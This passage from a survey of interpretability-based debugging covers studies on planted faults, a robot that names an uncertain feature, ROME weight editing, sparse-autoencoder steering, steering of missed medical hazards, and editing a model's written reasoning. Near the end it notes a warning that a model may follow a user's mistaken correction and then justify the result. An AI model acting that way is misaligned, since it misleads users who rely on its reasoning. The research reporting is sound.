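*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. However, it evaluates the explanations rather than the people using them, who can miss a signal that an explanation contains.

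Experiments with planted faults may even overstate how useful explanations are. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that such experiments usually show people only examples in which the fault appears. To show how hard a natural fault can be to find, they removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the rest learned to treat the word as a sign of a positive review, and its accuracy on test reviews that contained it fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, so someone who reads 20 explanations chosen at random has at best an even chance of seeing one that shows the fault. FIND's word clouds reduce this problem by summarizing the whole training set, provided that the fault has a feature of its own.

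### A robot that names what it has not learned

The system can also search for the gap itself and show the user where it is. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tried this with a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. Its software scores a movement by a weighted sum of four features: how upright the mug is, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. The software has to learn the weights from the demonstrations. If someone concentrates on keeping the mug upright, they may pass the laptop at varying distances, and the demonstrations don't show whether the distance is unimportant or the person just wasn't thinking about it.

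The method looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. It names the most likely ones in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations. It treats the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the named features and weak evidence about the others, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

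Twelve people tried three versions of the request with a real robot arm. In one, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement it had learned, so that they could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every version. On a normalized scale, the quality of the movements the robot then preferred rose by 0.021 after it named the feature, but fell by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after it showed its movement.

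The difference was highly significant, but it depended on how the software weighted the demonstrations. Only the version that named a feature used the special weighting, because only that version gave the software information about what people were attending to. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three versions, the differences were no longer significant. When they left the weighting out, quality fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by making the correction easier for the software to interpret.

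Naming the feature affected what people tried to correct. Those who watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem, while those who heard the feature named overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it. Participants did not find the work significantly easier when the feature was named, and they did not clearly prefer this version. Five liked it best, five preferred to see the movement, and two chose the plain request. One participant who preferred the movement said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path.

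In this study, Merker and colleagues made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so they tested the software's ability to find the gap only in simulation. The software also chooses from a list of features that its designers supply, so it can ask about the laptop but not about a cue that nobody thought to list, as the analyst's loading dock might have been.

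## Editing and steering larger models

People can't inspect every internal feature of a large model the way they did with FIND. Retraining a large model to fix one mistake is expensive and can change much of its other behavior. Researchers have tried to make more precise corrections by editing a few of the model's weights, changing its internal activity as it runs, or revising the reasoning it writes before answering.

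### Editing a fact in the weights

Model editing changes a trained model's weights to alter a specific fact or behavior without general retraining. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME first looks for where the model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, a model continues with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer produced "Seattle", then restored the original activity one point at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the end of the name was most effective at recovering that answer.

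ROME then edits a weight matrix W in one of those layers. It treats W as a lookup table, in which multiplying W by a vector k that represents the subject gives a vector that represents what the model associates with it. To replace the old association with a new one, v*, ROME computes

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

The added term is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, and ROME sets u so that the results for other subjects change as little as possible.

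Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a model helps identify where to edit it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They edited facts in many layers and found that the layer located by ROME's search was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. An accurate account of where a model recalls a fact may therefore not help anyone change it.

In 2026 it was still an open question whether knowing the cause of a model's output can help correct an error. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, treat this as unproven and distinguish it from using the cause to explain the error. Editing a model's weights can also affect knowledge that the edit was not meant to change. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, compares this problem to the side effects of steering.

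### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Steering raises or lowers internal activity while a model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. A single unit in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first need to separate the activity into features that people can recognize. They often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce the activity x at some layer of the model:

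x = Σ aⱼvⱼ + b + ε

Here aⱼ is the activity of internal feature j, vⱼ is the pattern it contributes, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training allows only a few features to be active at once, which encourages each to represent one concept.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a classifier of news articles. The autoencoder turned the 768 numbers that the classifier computed for each word or part of a word into 6,144 features, only eight of which could be active at a time. One feature responded to sports statistics. Five doctoral students used the features to explore the classifier's mistakes but did not correct any. They sometimes couldn't tell from the short extracts on the screen whether the classifier or the supposedly correct label was wrong.

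One way to steer a feature is to rescale its activity:

a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting m to −1 reduces the feature's activity to zero, setting it to 0 leaves the activity unchanged, and setting it to 1 doubles it. Suppose the truck classifier has a dock feature with an activity of 4 on the clip of parked trucks. With m at −1, the activity drops to 0, and the classifier finishes its calculation as if it had detected no dock. If the false alarm disappears, the analyst has confirmed the explanation and corrected the prediction.

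However, the correction lasts only while the steering is applied. Rescaling also can't activate a feature whose activity is 0, so it can remove a spurious cue but can't supply something the model missed. Other forms of steering can activate such a feature by setting it to a fixed value or adding its pattern directly.

### Eight practitioners correct an image model

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, tested rescaling with eight machine learning researchers and engineers, specialists rather than end users in DARPA's sense. Seven had never used steering. All eight worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the label that matches it best. The software ranked CLIP's internal features by attribution and showed a description of each feature along with images that strongly activated it. Participants first studied only this information, then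 received a slider for m and could watch the prediction change.

The researchers based two tasks on known weaknesses of CLIP. In the first, words written across an image overrode what the image showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job toward a lower-status one. Each task had two images, and the screen showed the correct label for each.

| | Written words | Gender bias |
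|---|---|---|
| Recognized the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

One participant fixed the first task on the fourth attempt without recognizing the problem or finding the responsible feature. Another recognized the problem but not the feature, and got the right answers by strengthening features related to bananas and cities until CLIP chose "Banana" and "Berlin". Anyone who knows the right answer can strengthen features this way without understanding the error, and it leaves the cause in place. Most participants instead suppressed the features they suspected, which tests their explanation of the error.

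The perfect success rate is weak evidence about harder cases, because participants could see the misleading words and the change of gender for themselves. One asked for a problem that people couldn't solve just by looking. Nobody checked whether the same slider settings would correct other images or spoil predictions that were already right, though three participants raised each concern. One suggested a global score so that users could weigh a local fix against its wider effects.

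Only one participant understood that the slider scaled a feature's activity. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it retrained the model. People with either misunderstanding might expect their correction to last after they close the program.

### Missed medical hazards

Basu and colleagues tested whether steering could correct a whole class of errors without a user choosing the settings for each case. They gave two language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous, for example because of a drug interaction or an allergic reaction. The models replied in prose, and a program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" to decide whether the model had detected a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 0.45. Steerling-8B, which routes its calculations through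 33,732 named concepts, detected 51.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate hazardous from benign cases. On Qwen, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, meaning it would score a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen benign one about 98% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen "knows" about hazards it fails to report.

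The probe's score may overstate this. A doctor wrote half the cases, and 66% of those were hazardous. Only 6% of the other half, which were real patient messages, were hazardous. A probe that only told the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe did much better, but some of its success could come from writing style. A probe also shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it writes a reply.

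The table gives the best result for each of four methods meant to turn this information into better replies. For the first method, it also gives the result with random concepts for comparison.

| Method | What it did | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling) | Set 20 hazard-related concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random comparison (Steerling) | Set random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
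| Autoencoder steering (Qwen) | Set 20 hazard-related features to their average level in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching (Qwen) | Added a correction pattern at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness separator vector (Qwen) | Added a correction pattern at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. Autoencoder steering changed nothing, even at double strength, although 3,695 features had a statistically significant association with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have contributed to the failure, because they trained it on only 62,662 words and word parts, all from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, so changing 20 may have made little difference.

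The two methods that helped are nearly identical. Each takes Qwen's average activity on the hazards it detected, subtracts its average activity on those it missed, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes. At a strength of 1, the separator vector fixed five misses and lost five correct detections, while a random pattern fixed seven and lost seven. The result of 19 fixed and four lost came at a strength of 10, which had no random comparison. At a strength of 5, a random pattern fixed three and lost nine, so the choice of pattern probably matters.

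Even this modest success may be overstated, because the researchers calculated the pattern from the same cases on which they tested it. They also don't report how many benign cases the steered model flagged, so steering may simply have made it flag more cases overall.

The program reading the replies also missed many valid warnings. It looked for "call your doctor", for example, but Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined version of the program, Qwen's measured sensitivity before steering rose from 0.45 to 0.73, so Qwen had actually flagged at least 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their comparison, because they used the same program before and after steering. But some of the 19 fixes could be changes in wording, and the correction pattern may partly reflect differences in phrasing.

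The two studies are therefore less contradictory than their success rates suggest. Labarta and colleagues let people adjust each prediction until it matched a known answer, and did not measure what else changed. Basu and colleagues applied one rule to every case and counted some of the damage. They tested only two fairly small models on one task. They also suggest using the probe without steering, to flag doubtful cases for a person to review.

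### Choosing what to steer

Autoencoder steering can work better when researchers choose the features more carefully. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple methods steered language models better than autoencoders did. Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that many of the autoencoder features had poor labels. They relabeled features by checking which ones became active on forum posts that users had tagged with topics such as baseball. They then strengthened a feature while the model answered an unrelated request, and another model rated whether the answer was fluent, followed the request and included the topic.

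The reply shows that the benchmark underestimated autoencoders. With the new labels, using them to steer Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. But it still did worse than asking the model to mention the topic, and the method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

Adding a topic also differs from correcting an error. When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

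Their result matters for users, who rely on labels to decide which feature to change. In Labarta and colleagues' study, four of the eight participants found the feature descriptions confusing, but seven valued the example images.

Duan's work partly addresses the request of the participant who wanted a global score. Duan steered 300 features in each of four language models and measured how consistent the effects were and how much they disturbed other features. Statistics available before steering, such as how closely a feature's pattern resembles those of other features, helped predict both. Choosing features by these predictions reduced side effects in new texts. It also made the effects more consistent in GPT-2-small, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. A tool could use such predictions to warn users about a risky slider, though it would need to be calibrated separately for each model.

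### Editing written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can read and edit this text without knowing anything about the model's internal features, which makes it the closest thing large models have to EluciDebug's word bars.

However, the reasoning is often long, and errors are hard to find. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool that checks each step and shows how errors spread to later ones. On 13 examples, it caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong, so users still had to check each warning. Sixteen participants rated it highly for locating errors, though some complained that it didn't help fix them.

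*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets users edit a model's reasoning. Its prototype, HIPPO, displays the reasoning as a tree of topics. Users can add, rewrite or delete any part, and HIPPO pauses to ask questions where their preferences or circumstances matter. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

Sixteen people tried HIPPO and a version that showed the reasoning as plain, editable text. They used each on a personal dilemma, such as whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline, and rated the experience from 1 to 7.

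| Average rating | Plain text | HIPPO | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes, barely |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |

Every participant answered HIPPO's questions, but they rarely edited the tree without being asked. One said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Users of the 2011 email prototype had the same difficulty when they faced thousands of words. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study could not measure whether edits fixed errors. Pang and colleagues don't claim the edits made the answers more accurate.

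Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Deep Interaction*. In their system, a user edits the model's faulty step as if revising a document. The software shortens the text before the edit, hides its numbers, highlights the edited passage and removes most of what follows. Another model condenses the result into a new prompt, which goes to the original model along with the question.

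Zhou and colleagues compared editing with telling the model about its error in conversation. On 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions, the model answered 54% correctly at first. One round of correction raised this to 65% with conversation and 75% with editing, and four rounds raised it to 80% with conversation and 87% with editing. They report that editing improved the success rate of corrections by more than 25%, but this is a relative figure. In mathematics, for example, the rate rose 17 percentage points, from 55% to 72%. Editing also used about 40% less text. The gains were smaller with a weaker model. After one round of correction on a set of Chinese university entrance questions, a seven-billion-parameter model answered 41.8% correctly with editing and 40.6% with conversation.

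Most of these edits came from a program with access to the correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues compared it with university students on 200 problems that the model had initially failed. After four rounds, the model had reached the right answer on 150 problems with the program's help and 172 with the students'. The students' success is encouraging, but they had strong academic backgrounds, and the method depends on users who can recognize a faulty step.

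Neither study shows that the edited reasoning determines the answer. HIPPO highlights the parts of the tree that match each sentence of the answer in meaning, but it does not test whether one caused the other. Deep Interaction turns the edits into a new prompt, and the model uses it to write new reasoning. Its higher scores show that the edits influence the answer, but a good hint could have the same effect even if the model did not follow the edited steps. Zhou and colleagues also saw models reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, so the answer does not always follow from the reasoning.

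A more direct test would change one step, leave everything else alone and check whether the answer changes as the edited step implies. It should include wrong edits as well as right ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a user's mistaken correction and then justify the result, but they did not measure how often this happens.
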